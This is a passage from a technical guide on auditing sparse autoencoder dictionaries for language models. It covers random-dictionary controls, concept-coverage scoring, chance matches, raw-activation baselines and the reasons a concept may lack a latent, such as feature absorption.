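Interpretation and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls had a trained encoder, so their good scores don't show that a random dictionary would do as well. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control here, and it did clearly worse. Its probing score was 0.138 above chance, compared with 0.221 for the trained dictionary. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretation scores above 0.7, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Still, some latents with a random encoder had convincing labels for abstract ideas, so a few good examples don't show that a dictionary has learned anything.

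The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying close enough to any of the 73,728 random starting directions for a latent to reach it exactly. But a latent can move partway toward a feature. If the feature is at right angles to the starting direction, the latent can combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of the feature and still satisfy the constraint. Its cosine similarity to the feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

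Partial learning probably doesn't explain all of the control's success. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the overlap in this example to about 0.31, editing scores fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing scores from 0.659 to 0.637. They suspect that ordinary training is often "lazy", meaning that the dictionary learns to use its initial directions well without moving them far. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they started, and finished at 0.86.

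A score needs a baseline for comparison, as the editing results show. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained dictionaries and all the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about what an edit that did nothing would score. In Llama, one control dictionary had an explained variance of 0.000 and scored exactly at chance on probing, but its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. An auditor who saw only the 0.485 might think that the control dictionary partly worked.

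### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, while the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

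The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is the most worrying result in the paper for an auditor checking whether a model represents something rare, and the auditor could not detect the problem from a dictionary's explained variance.

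The percentages may not carry over to real models. The artificial data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 100 would mean one for every 23, which should make features easier to separate if L0 is close to the number of features really active. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. When they tried a more structured artificial dataset, recovery was again poor for everything except TopK. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen controls stayed competitive with the trained version. This test therefore gives an auditor little reason to prefer a TopK dictionary.

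### Dictionaries trained on random models

Heap and colleagues randomized the model instead of the dictionary. They trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on Pythia, a family of small open models, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input), and in others they randomized those too. For each dictionary, they labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and scored the labels by fuzzing.

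In many settings the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. A further control, which replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, scored near chance. This suggests that giving each token a consistent input vector is enough to produce many latents with good labels. Text is already made of sparse, meaningful units, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. For example, a latent that fires on the word "doctor" is easy to label even if the model has learned nothing about doctors.

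Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we'd expect if latents there track more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. An auditor can calculate this entropy from the texts that activate a latent, using little compute. High entropy alone doesn't show that a dictionary is good, though, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer.

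Neither kind of control shows that dictionaries learn nothing. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries may capture information in trained models that random models lack, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that random dictionary parts and random models test different explanations for a good score. Freezing part of a dictionary measures how much of the score is available without learning that part, while using a random model measures how much comes from the text and the model's architecture, so a dictionary could pass one test and fail the other.

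Some experiments find large differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues discuss earlier work on chess, where dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They think this is because useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare the way words are. They also cite work in which interpretation scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and in their own experiments the gap in scores was wider for the smallest Pythia models. So interpretation scores can detect learning in some settings, but an auditor can't assume they do in a large language model without running the control.

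### A dictionary that needs no training

If a method that takes far less computation gets the same probing score, the score can't be evidence that the SAE's training found anything special. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, June 2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services, tests such a method. It keeps only the sign of each number in an activation and treats a concept as a set of dimensions with a characteristic pattern of signs. For their main comparison, the researchers took these patterns from the unembedding matrix, the part of the model that turns its final activation into scores for the next token. This requires no training, no text and no runs of the model.

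The researchers compared 16,000 of these sign concepts with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 25 of Gemma 3 4B, on four of SAEBench's probing datasets. With one latent or concept, the SAE was 89.1% accurate and the sign dictionary 83.7%. The scores were 94.7% and 93.6% with ten, and 94.4% and 94.6% with fifty. A dictionary with 262k latents did no better than the sign dictionary on the two datasets they tried. The sign dictionary did worst at layer 5, where it was about 7 points behind with five or ten concepts.

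At layer 25, the SAE's advantage was largest when the classifier could use only one latent. This case matters most to an auditor who wants to identify and name a latent. The comparison suggests that probing scores with twenty or fifty latents are a very poor measure of the quality of individual latents.

Even the advantage with one latent depends on how the sign method computes the average activation it subtracts before taking signs. When the researchers computed that average from running text instead of isolated tokens, the gap on two of the datasets shrank from 5.9 points to 1.8. They wrote their own version of the SAEBench test and left out half its datasets, so these figures aren't comparable with published SAEBench scores.

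The sign method also passed a random-model control that interpretation scores often fail. In the trained versions of three models, it detected all or nearly all of about 175 hand-picked concepts. In the random versions, it detected none in two of the models and 11 in the third. The test used isolated tokens, so it doesn't directly answer Heap and colleagues, but it shows that a concept test can be sensitive to training.

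### Judging a random sample blind

Publishers and researchers show their best latents, but the frozen controls also produced attractive examples. A fairer way to judge a dictionary is to pick latents at random, hide where they came from, and count all of them, including the ones that make no sense.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the quality of dictionaries with 65,536 latents at layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B. They drew 1,000 latents uniformly from each dictionary and collected ten texts that strongly activated each latent, each from a different document. A language model then judged the texts without being given the type of dictionary or the latent's values. A latent passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

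In an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, 172 latents (17.2%) passed. In a dictionary trained on the average activation over a passage, instead of on single tokens, 348 passed. The researchers were proposing this second kind of dictionary, and their test favors the kind of latent it was designed to learn. The judge was a language model, so its decisions may differ from a human reader's.

A latent can fail this census and still have a clear meaning. One that fires on a single fixed phrase, for example, may be exactly what some audits need. But the result does limit what high interpretation scores can show, because most latents in a dictionary could have accurate labels while only a minority track anything more abstract than wording. That would also fit what Heap and colleagues found.

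An auditor can run a smaller census. With 1,000 latents, a pass rate of 17.2% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 20%. With 100 latents, a rate of 17% has an interval of about 11% to 26%, which is wide but good enough to tell a mostly abstract dictionary from a mostly lexical one. The auditor should write down the passing rule and draw the sample before looking at any labels.

### What to run, and when to stop

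None of these scores has an accepted passing threshold. Korznikov and colleagues advise interpreting the gap between a dictionary and its controls separately for each score, rather than combining the gaps into one verdict. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each can show that the next isn't worth running.

1. Reproduce the publisher's figures. Run the dictionary on some general text, leaving out any special tokens that the publisher left out, and compare L0 and explained variance with the published values. Count the latents that never fire as well. If the figures are far off, the auditor has probably loaded the wrong layer, site, model version or scaling. Stop until the cause is clear, because every later result would be meaningless.

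2. Repeat the measurement on the audit's own texts, and add the raw increase in loss. If reconstruction is much worse than on general text, stop any search for missing concepts. A latent that passes its own tests can still be useful, but failure to find one would show very little.

3. Make a control dictionary. Chanin made one by randomizing a dictionary's weights and adjusting the threshold until its L0 matched the original's, which requires no training. A frozen-encoder control is more demanding, because its threshold and directions do learn. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, to train each of their dictionaries, so some outside auditors could afford one. The auditor should keep the width and L0 the same as in the published dictionary.

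4. Judge a random sample blind. Mix latents from the published dictionary with latents from the control, hide the labels and apply the same rule to both. Compute each latent's token entropy too. If the judge passes about as many control latents as real ones, stop describing latents by their labels. If most real latents fire on single tokens, the auditor can continue but should treat each one as a word detector until a test with different wording shows otherwise.

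5. Probe for a few concepts that the model almost certainly represents, such as the language of a text or the programming language of some code. Use one latent, and give the control the same examples. If the published dictionary doesn't beat the control by more than the noise between repeated runs, stop before measuring coverage. The same test couldn't give a meaningful answer about a harder concept.

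6. Test editing only if the audit will claim that a latent affects behaviour. Change the latent while keeping the reconstruction error in place, then compare the effect with no edit at all and with equally large changes to randomly chosen latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend using replacement values that occur naturally and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour. If the chosen latent has no more effect on the target behaviour than random ones do, drop the causal claim. Claims about when the latent fires can still stand, since they rest on different tests.

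## Measuring which concepts the dictionary covers

Once a dictionary has outperformed its controls on a few easy concepts, the auditor can ask how many of the concepts that matter to the audit have their own latent. Concept coverage is the share of concepts on a fixed list for which at least one latent passes a stated test. Coverage can be high even if the dictionary has learned very little, because the auditor searches thousands of latents for each concept and keeps the best one.

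### Where coverage scores come from

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced a coverage score for small language models trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves. These models are never given the board, but linear probes can recover it from their activations. For every position, a program can check whether each concept is present. There are 768 concepts for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), such as a white knight on f3, and 128 for Othello.

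The researchers counted a latent as "on" when its value was above some fraction t of its maximum. They then measured how well each latent *i* matched each concept *g* with the F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is on exactly when the concept is present. Coverage is the average of the best scores over the list of concepts G:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i, t; g).$$

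The best dictionary scored 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello. Dictionaries trained on random models scored 0.11 and 0.27, and linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99. The 0.48 is an average across the chess concepts, not the share of them that had a latent. Half the concepts could have had a nearly perfect latent, or all of them could have had a mediocre one.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the whole board. For each concept, they used 1,000 games to find every latent for which the concept was present at least 95% of the time the latent was on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the concept whenever any of those latents was on. These predictions scored 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many latents turn on for a piece on a square only in particular situations.

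Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested ordinary language models on 61 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment and language identification. For each task, they fitted a one-variable logistic classifier to every latent and kept the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\ -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log s(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log(1 - s(w z_i + b))\,\big].$$

Here *y* is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, *s* is the logistic function, and *z* is the latent's value before the activation function. On a balanced task, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and a perfect classifier gives 0.

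Using the value from before the activation function makes the test more lenient, because that value can include signal that the dictionary discards. In the French court ruling example, the sarcasm latent had a value of 0.2 before the threshold and 0 after it. An auditor who wants to know when a latent fires should use the value after the threshold. In either case, the auditor should report which value they used.

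Both scores depend on which concepts the researchers choose. Gao and colleagues say their score relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A coverage figure is therefore the share of the chosen concepts that the dictionary covers, and can't be read as a share of everything the model represents.

### The concept list and the examples

The auditor should write the list of concepts before looking at any latent labels, because a list drawn from the labels would give coverage near 100% with any dictionary. Each concept needs a definition that settles borderline cases, such as whether "two tablets" counts as a drug dosage. At this stage, the auditor should also write down the rule for counting a concept as covered.

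Overlapping entries in a concept list can inflate the count of concepts a dictionary covers. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared dictionaries for satellite-image models against 159 classes from published maps. Several maps had their own class for water or forest, so one latent that matched water well could be counted many times. For some analyses, the researchers therefore sorted the classes into 20 groups. An auditor could group overlapping concepts in the same way and report the counts with and without grouping.

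For each concept, the auditor then needs positive examples with varied wording and hard negatives, or near misses. For drug dosages, the hard negatives would include blood pressure readings and recipes that give quantities in milligrams.

Sometimes the right negatives don't exist. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tried to compare two classes of detector event while holding constant the number of one kind of pulse, but found no usable pairs because that number almost determined the class. An auditor in this position can't tell whether a latent tracks the concept or the property that accompanies it, and should name both.

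With the examples ready, the rest of the procedure is mechanical:

1. Divide the examples into two halves, keeping texts from the same document or author together.
2. Run the texts through the model and give each latent one value per text, such as its maximum over the tokens.
3. On one half, score every latent against every concept and select the best latent for each.
4. On the other half, score only the selected latents.
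5. Count the concepts whose latent passes, and repeat the whole search with the baselines described below.

### Scoring one latent

A common score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a random positive example gives the latent a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For latent *j* and concept *c*,

$$A_j(c) = \Pr(z_j^+ > z_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(z_j^+ = z_j^-).$$

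An unrelated latent has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. A latent that is consistently lower on the concept has an AUROC below 0.5. Benson and colleagues counted these latents too, by taking the larger of A and 1 − A. Their unique coverage is the number of concepts for which at least one latent reaches a threshold τ:

$$\text{UCov}_\tau = \Big|\big\{\,c : \max_j\, \max\big(A_j(c),\, 1 - A_j(c)\big) \ge \tau\,\big\}\Big|.$$

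The auditor divides by the length of the list to get concept coverage. For held-out coverage, the auditor chooses *j* on one half of the data and computes A on the other half.

F1 instead treats each latent as either on or off. Precision, P, is the share of the texts activating the latent that contain the concept. Recall, R, is the share of the texts containing the concept that activate the latent. F1 combines them:

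$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

These invented results show how the scores can disagree. The auditor has 100 texts with drug dosages and 100 medical texts with numbers but no dosages. To keep the AUROC simple, each latent has the same value whenever it fires.

| Latent | Positives it fires on | Negatives it fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosages | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
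| Medical text | 100 | 80 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Insulin doses | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Always on | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A latent that is always on has an F1 of 0.67 here, so a passing mark of 0.6 would be too low. The insulin latent fires only on examples of the concept, but it fails on both scores because it fires on only a tenth of them.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between detecting a concept and separating it. A latent detects a concept if it fires on every case, and separates it if it also fires on nothing else. In the table, the medical text latent and the always-on latent both detect dosages but don't separate them, so detection alone is very little evidence that the dictionary covers a concept.

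Zhang and colleagues tested 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on a simple concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens the latent fired on approximately matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. For example, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". In general, the latents seemed to track something like the letter being near the start.

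A rule written to describe the latent for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Testing on held-out tokens doesn't correct for a test set that leaves out most of the cases where the latent misfires.

Rare concepts cause a similar problem. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a dosage, and the dosage latent still fires on 90% of those texts but on only 1% of the others. About 92% of the texts that activate it would contain no dosage. AUROC wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which tests dictionaries for image models on categories that are rare in the test data, reports the area under the precision–recall curve for this reason. An auditor who wants to use a latent as a monitor should also measure its precision on ordinary text.

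### One latent or a group

So far each concept has been matched to one latent, which is called one-to-one matching. In many-to-one matching, a group of latents can represent a concept together. If each latent covers only part of the concept, the auditor can count the concept as present when any of them fires. If each latent is broader than the concept, the auditor can require all of them to fire. For example, a dictionary with no latent for French legal text could still count as covering it if the latents for French text and legal language fire together on such text.

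Zhang and colleagues tried the stricter rule on image and text dictionaries. For the tench, a fish, the F1 rose from 0.446 with one latent to 0.768 when they required five to fire together. In their ReLU dictionaries, 13 of 15 concepts did best with several latents. But when they included TopK dictionaries, a single TopK latent gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15, so requiring several latents doesn't always help.

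Groups of latents usually do better than single latents on language-model benchmarks. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B averaged an AUROC of 0.791 over 113 tasks with one latent and 0.859 with five. As with sparse probing, a larger group can represent a concept that no single latent tracks. One-to-one matching is therefore better for naming, monitoring or editing a latent, while many-to-one matching is more useful for checking whether the dictionary has kept the information at all.

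The auditor also has to decide whether one latent can count for several concepts. A latent for yellow could reasonably contribute to "yellow head" and "yellow throat", but counting it as a full match for both would exaggerate how finely the dictionary distinguishes them. Counting each latent only once avoids this, but it limits the number of concepts covered to the number of latents and makes comparisons with a smaller representation unfair.

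A stricter test is whether only one latent represents the concept. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 and tested it on six relations, such as a person's birth city. Their score, based on how much more the best latent reveals about a relation than the second-best one does, was 0.000 for all six. No latent stood out, but the dictionary may still have had latents for these relations, because two equally good latents would also score zero.

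### Image dictionaries and human annotations

The most careful comparison of these matching rules uses image models, for which researchers have large sets of human annotations. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 latents on two models, CLIP and DINOv2.

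They built each group one latent at a time. They picked the latent that best matched the concept, set aside the images it accounted for, and repeated this on the remaining images until another latent no longer improved the group's F1. They recommend groups of up to three, chosen with a version of F1 that favors precision, since the other latents in a group can make up for one latent's low recall.

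These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores worked badly because they tended to repeat one another and add errors. With ten latents from one 256-latent dictionary for everyday scenes, that approach scored 0.08, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE, while the step-by-step method scored 0.34. Even the best groups scored well below linear probes on the CLIP activations, so the dictionaries recovered only part of the annotated information as latents.

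Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained SAE's score because wider untrained dictionaries matched the annotations better by chance. The subtraction matters when comparing a 16k dictionary with a 262k one.

They then tested whether the matched latents responded to the concept itself. They used an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one image had one kind of object removed. They measured how often the matched group of latents switched on when the concept appeared and off when it disappeared. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, so this test separated them from trained SAEs much more clearly than the matching scores did.

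A good match did not guarantee a good result on the edited pictures. Across the bird dictionaries, the two scores tended to rise together, but for everyday scenes the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. One latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis-related pictures, one with no visible ball. An auditor of a language model can make equivalent pairs much more easily by rewriting sentences.

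Some apparent failures came from the annotations. For birds with orange upperparts, the matched group picked out orange birds, but in three of the top four pictures the orange was on the underparts. In another case, the group correctly detected a striped breast that the annotators had missed. An auditor should check a sample of the supposed errors before attributing them to the latent.

### Matches by luck

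Suppose the auditor has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and a latent that has nothing to do with the concept. If its values vary continuously, so that there are no ties, its AUROC will average 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.058.$$

A passing mark of 0.70 is about 3.45 standard deviations above 0.5. On a normal curve, the probability of scoring that high is about 0.00028, so about 5 of 16,384 such latents would pass by chance, or about 73 of 262,144. The normal curve somewhat overstates how often extreme scores occur here, and the exact figures are closer to 4 and 60. Including latents that are unusually low on the concept doubles these numbers.

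Nearly every concept on the list would then have a match, including a meaningless one made by dividing the texts at random. More examples reduce the problem quickly. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the expected number of latents in the wider dictionary that match by chance is about 0.1.

Latents that are silent on most texts behave differently, because most comparisons between a positive and a negative are ties. For a latent with only one possible value when it fires, the formula becomes

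$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ - r_-),$$

where *r* is the share of positives or negatives on which it fires. To reach 0.70, it must fire on at least 40% of the positives. An unrelated latent that fires on 1% of texts would have to fire on at least 20 of the 50 positives, which essentially never happens. The figures of 5 and 73 are therefore far too high for a dictionary made up of such latents.

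But a latent that is inactive on most tokens may still fire somewhere in most texts. If it fires on 1% of tokens at random and each text has 200 tokens, it will fire at least once in about 87% of the texts. Its maximum or average over a text then varies almost continuously, so chance matches become a risk again. They are also a risk when a test uses values taken before the activation function, as Gao and colleagues' test does.

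A useful latent can also have trouble passing because it is inactive on most inputs. In the main satellite dictionaries, the average latent was active on 1.6% of pixels, but a latent had to fire on at least 30% of a class to reach an AUROC of 0.65 by firing on that class. Benson and colleagues found that 80% of the working latents in one dictionary matched none of their 20 groups. Some of those latents may, like the insulin latent, be accurate but too narrow to pass.

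Testing on held-out data removes most lucky matches. Suppose the auditor selects the best latent on 50 positives and 50 negatives and tests it on another 50 of each. An unrelated latent has a 0.00028 chance of passing the new test, however well it did in the selection. For 100 concepts that the dictionary doesn't cover, the expected number of false passes is about 0.03. A real match should score about as well on new data, as in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, where one latent had an AUROC of 0.832 on the data used to find it and 0.840 on new data.

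Splitting a small dataset makes the selection less reliable, though. With only 25 positives and 25 negatives in each half, the best of 16,384 unrelated latents would typically score about 0.8 in the selection by chance. It could easily outscore a latent that does track the concept, with a true AUROC of 0.75, and then fail the test, so the auditor would record a miss for a concept that has a latent. Collecting more examples helps, as does testing the ten best candidates and raising the passing mark to allow for ten attempts.

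To estimate how many concepts would pass by chance, the auditor randomly shuffles the positive and negative labels, repeats the whole search, including the selection and the test, and counts the concepts that pass. The auditor does this a few hundred times with the same latents, so the estimate accounts for their ties and their correlations with one another. If several examples come from one document, the auditor should shuffle labels between documents instead of between individual examples.

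Neither method deals with a misleading correlation, such as one between sarcasm and exclamation marks. Only hard negatives can expose it.

### What the raw activations already cover

A high count can also come from the activations themselves. Benson and colleagues studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite images for each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. They counted how many of the 159 map classes had a match among those raw numbers, and did the same for several dictionaries with 1,024 latents:

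| Representation | Classes with AUROC of at least 0.60 | Classes with AUROC of at least 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK with frozen decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

The raw embedding covered 151 of the 159 classes, more than any of the SAEs, with a sixteenth as many candidates. The Matryoshka dictionary's coverage of 146 classes is less impressive against that baseline. The untrained dictionary matched 120 classes because random combinations of the embedding's 64 numbers retain much of the information in them. These matches weren't luck, because the researchers used up to 2,500 pixels from each class and as many from outside it, which for a common class gives an unrelated feature's score a standard deviation of about 0.008.

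The raw numbers did so well because each one tracked many concepts. A typical raw number matched 12 of the 20 concept groups, whereas 88% of the working Matryoshka latents matched at most one. Mixing signals this way raises coverage, even though SAEs are trained to separate mixed signals. An auditor should therefore also report how many concepts each matched latent responds to. That count needs its own control, because 89% of the latents in the frozen-decoder dictionary also matched at most one group, so sparsity alone could produce the result. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

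Latents sometimes do better than the raw baseline. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the best latents did substantially better than the best individual numbers in the residual stream. The results may differ because they used latent values from before the activation function, which had not been set to zero for inactive latents, while the satellite study used the sparse values. The models and concepts were also very different, so an auditor can't assume that either result will hold for a new dictionary.

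For comparison, the auditor repeats the search on the raw activation dimensions with the same examples, split and passing mark, and trains a linear probe on all the dimensions together. If one raw dimension detects a concept as well as the best latent does, the dictionary hasn't made the concept easier to detect, although its latent may be more specific. If the probe succeeds but no latent does, the activations contain information that the dictionary hasn't isolated in a single latent, perhaps because several narrower latents each cover part of the concept. If the probe also fails, the lack of a matching latent is weak evidence against the dictionary, since the information may not be available at that layer.

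## Finding out why a concept has no latent

A model may still represent a concept even if no latent passes the test for it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, which Gemma 2 2B clearly represents. They tried the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with 16k and 65k latents, and the best latents did not match a linear probe on the raw activations in any of them.

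When a dictionary seems to have no latent for a concept the model represents, more specific latents may have taken over the concept, the training text may have contained too few examples of it, or many latents may each cover a part of it. The concept may also be in the reconstruction error, or have a latent whose label hides it. Sometimes training with another seed would have produced the latent. An auditor can often tell these causes apart with four tests, but it helps to know first how each arises.

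### Feature absorption

Absorption can happen when one feature is present only if another one is. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both the word and its first letter has two features active on it. Suppose both features have a strength of 1 and their directions are at right angles. A dictionary with one latent for each feature needs both latents to reconstruct the activation, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ if each active latent adds λ.

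The loss is lower if the "short" latent points halfway between the two features. With a value of √2, that latent reconstructs the activation perfectly by itself, for a penalty of λ. The "starts with S" latent now has to stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much of the S direction. It still fires on other words that start with S, so it looks like a good detector with an arbitrary gap.

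Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed in a direction that combined the two features.

The same thing happens in a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 3, with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

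To test whether this contribution mattered, they asked the model for the word's first letter and switched off latents one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent affected the answer much more than any other and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe's direction. Then

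$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words for which several latents absorb the feature together and words on which the main latent fires weakly. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already moved the information about the word's first letter to the token at which it will answer.

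Absorption can also be gradual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft form in which a general latent, such as one for tennis, gets weaker as a specific one, such as one for tennis rackets, gets stronger. The paper reports both forms in dictionaries for image models. A softly absorbed latent might fire on every positive example and still have a poor AUROC, because its values are low on many of them. The auditor can check for this by correlating the two latents' values on texts where the specific latent fires. If the general latent tracks the broader concept properly, the correlation should be positive.

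A dictionary may also keep the general concept and drop the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model each fruit as a shared "fruit" direction plus a direction of its own with length α. If *k* fruits are active at once, separate latents cost λ*k*, while a single fruit latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²*k*. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

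The threshold is 2α² when two fruits are active. When only one is active, using the shared latent never lowers the loss, so the formula gives no reason to drop "apple" from a dictionary if fruits rarely appear together in one activation. The evidence from real dictionaries is indirect. In Pythia-160m, researchers compared latents' similarity to a word family's shared direction with their similarity to its members' directions, and the result varied across families roughly as the theory predicts. They developed this measure after their preregistered one turned out to depend heavily on family size, but they then confirmed it on new families.

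### Rare concepts and gaps in the training text

Training minimizes the average loss, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects that loss, even if it helps a lot on that one token. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a dictionary from Templeton and colleagues that had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places like coffee shops and street intersections. Templeton and colleagues suggested that reliably capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take a billion latents.

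Muhamed and colleagues tested whether more relevant text would help. They started with a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for the first Gemma 2B model, already trained on the OpenWebText collection. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText, then continued training the dictionary on that text. For comparison, they continued training another copy on OpenWebText as a whole.

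A word counted as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. The specialized dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers. The extra text came from the original collection, so at least some of the physics was probably already there, as a very small share of the text. However, a latent that promotes a physics word doesn't necessarily fire on the corresponding concept, so word coverage is a weaker test than concept coverage.

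If the training text is public, as it is for Llama Scope, the auditor can count how often the concept occurs. Otherwise, the auditor can continue training one copy of the dictionary on text rich in the concept and another on the same amount of ordinary text. If only the first copy gains a latent for the concept, the original mix of text is a likely cause of the gap. Muhamed and colleagues needed less than 12 hours on four graphics cards for runs like these. Any new latent belongs to the retrained dictionary, so it doesn't count as coverage by the published one.

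### Concepts spread over many latents

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral and Llama models represent the days of the week and the months in circles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues later found similar curves for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). Moving an activation along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

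A circle spans two dimensions, but each latent has only one direction. Suppose N latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle and only one can fire at a time. The points farthest from any latent are π/N radians away, so their reconstruction error is sin(π/N) times the activation's length. Keeping the error below 10% takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. If two latents can fire together, three evenly spaced ones can reconstruct every point exactly.

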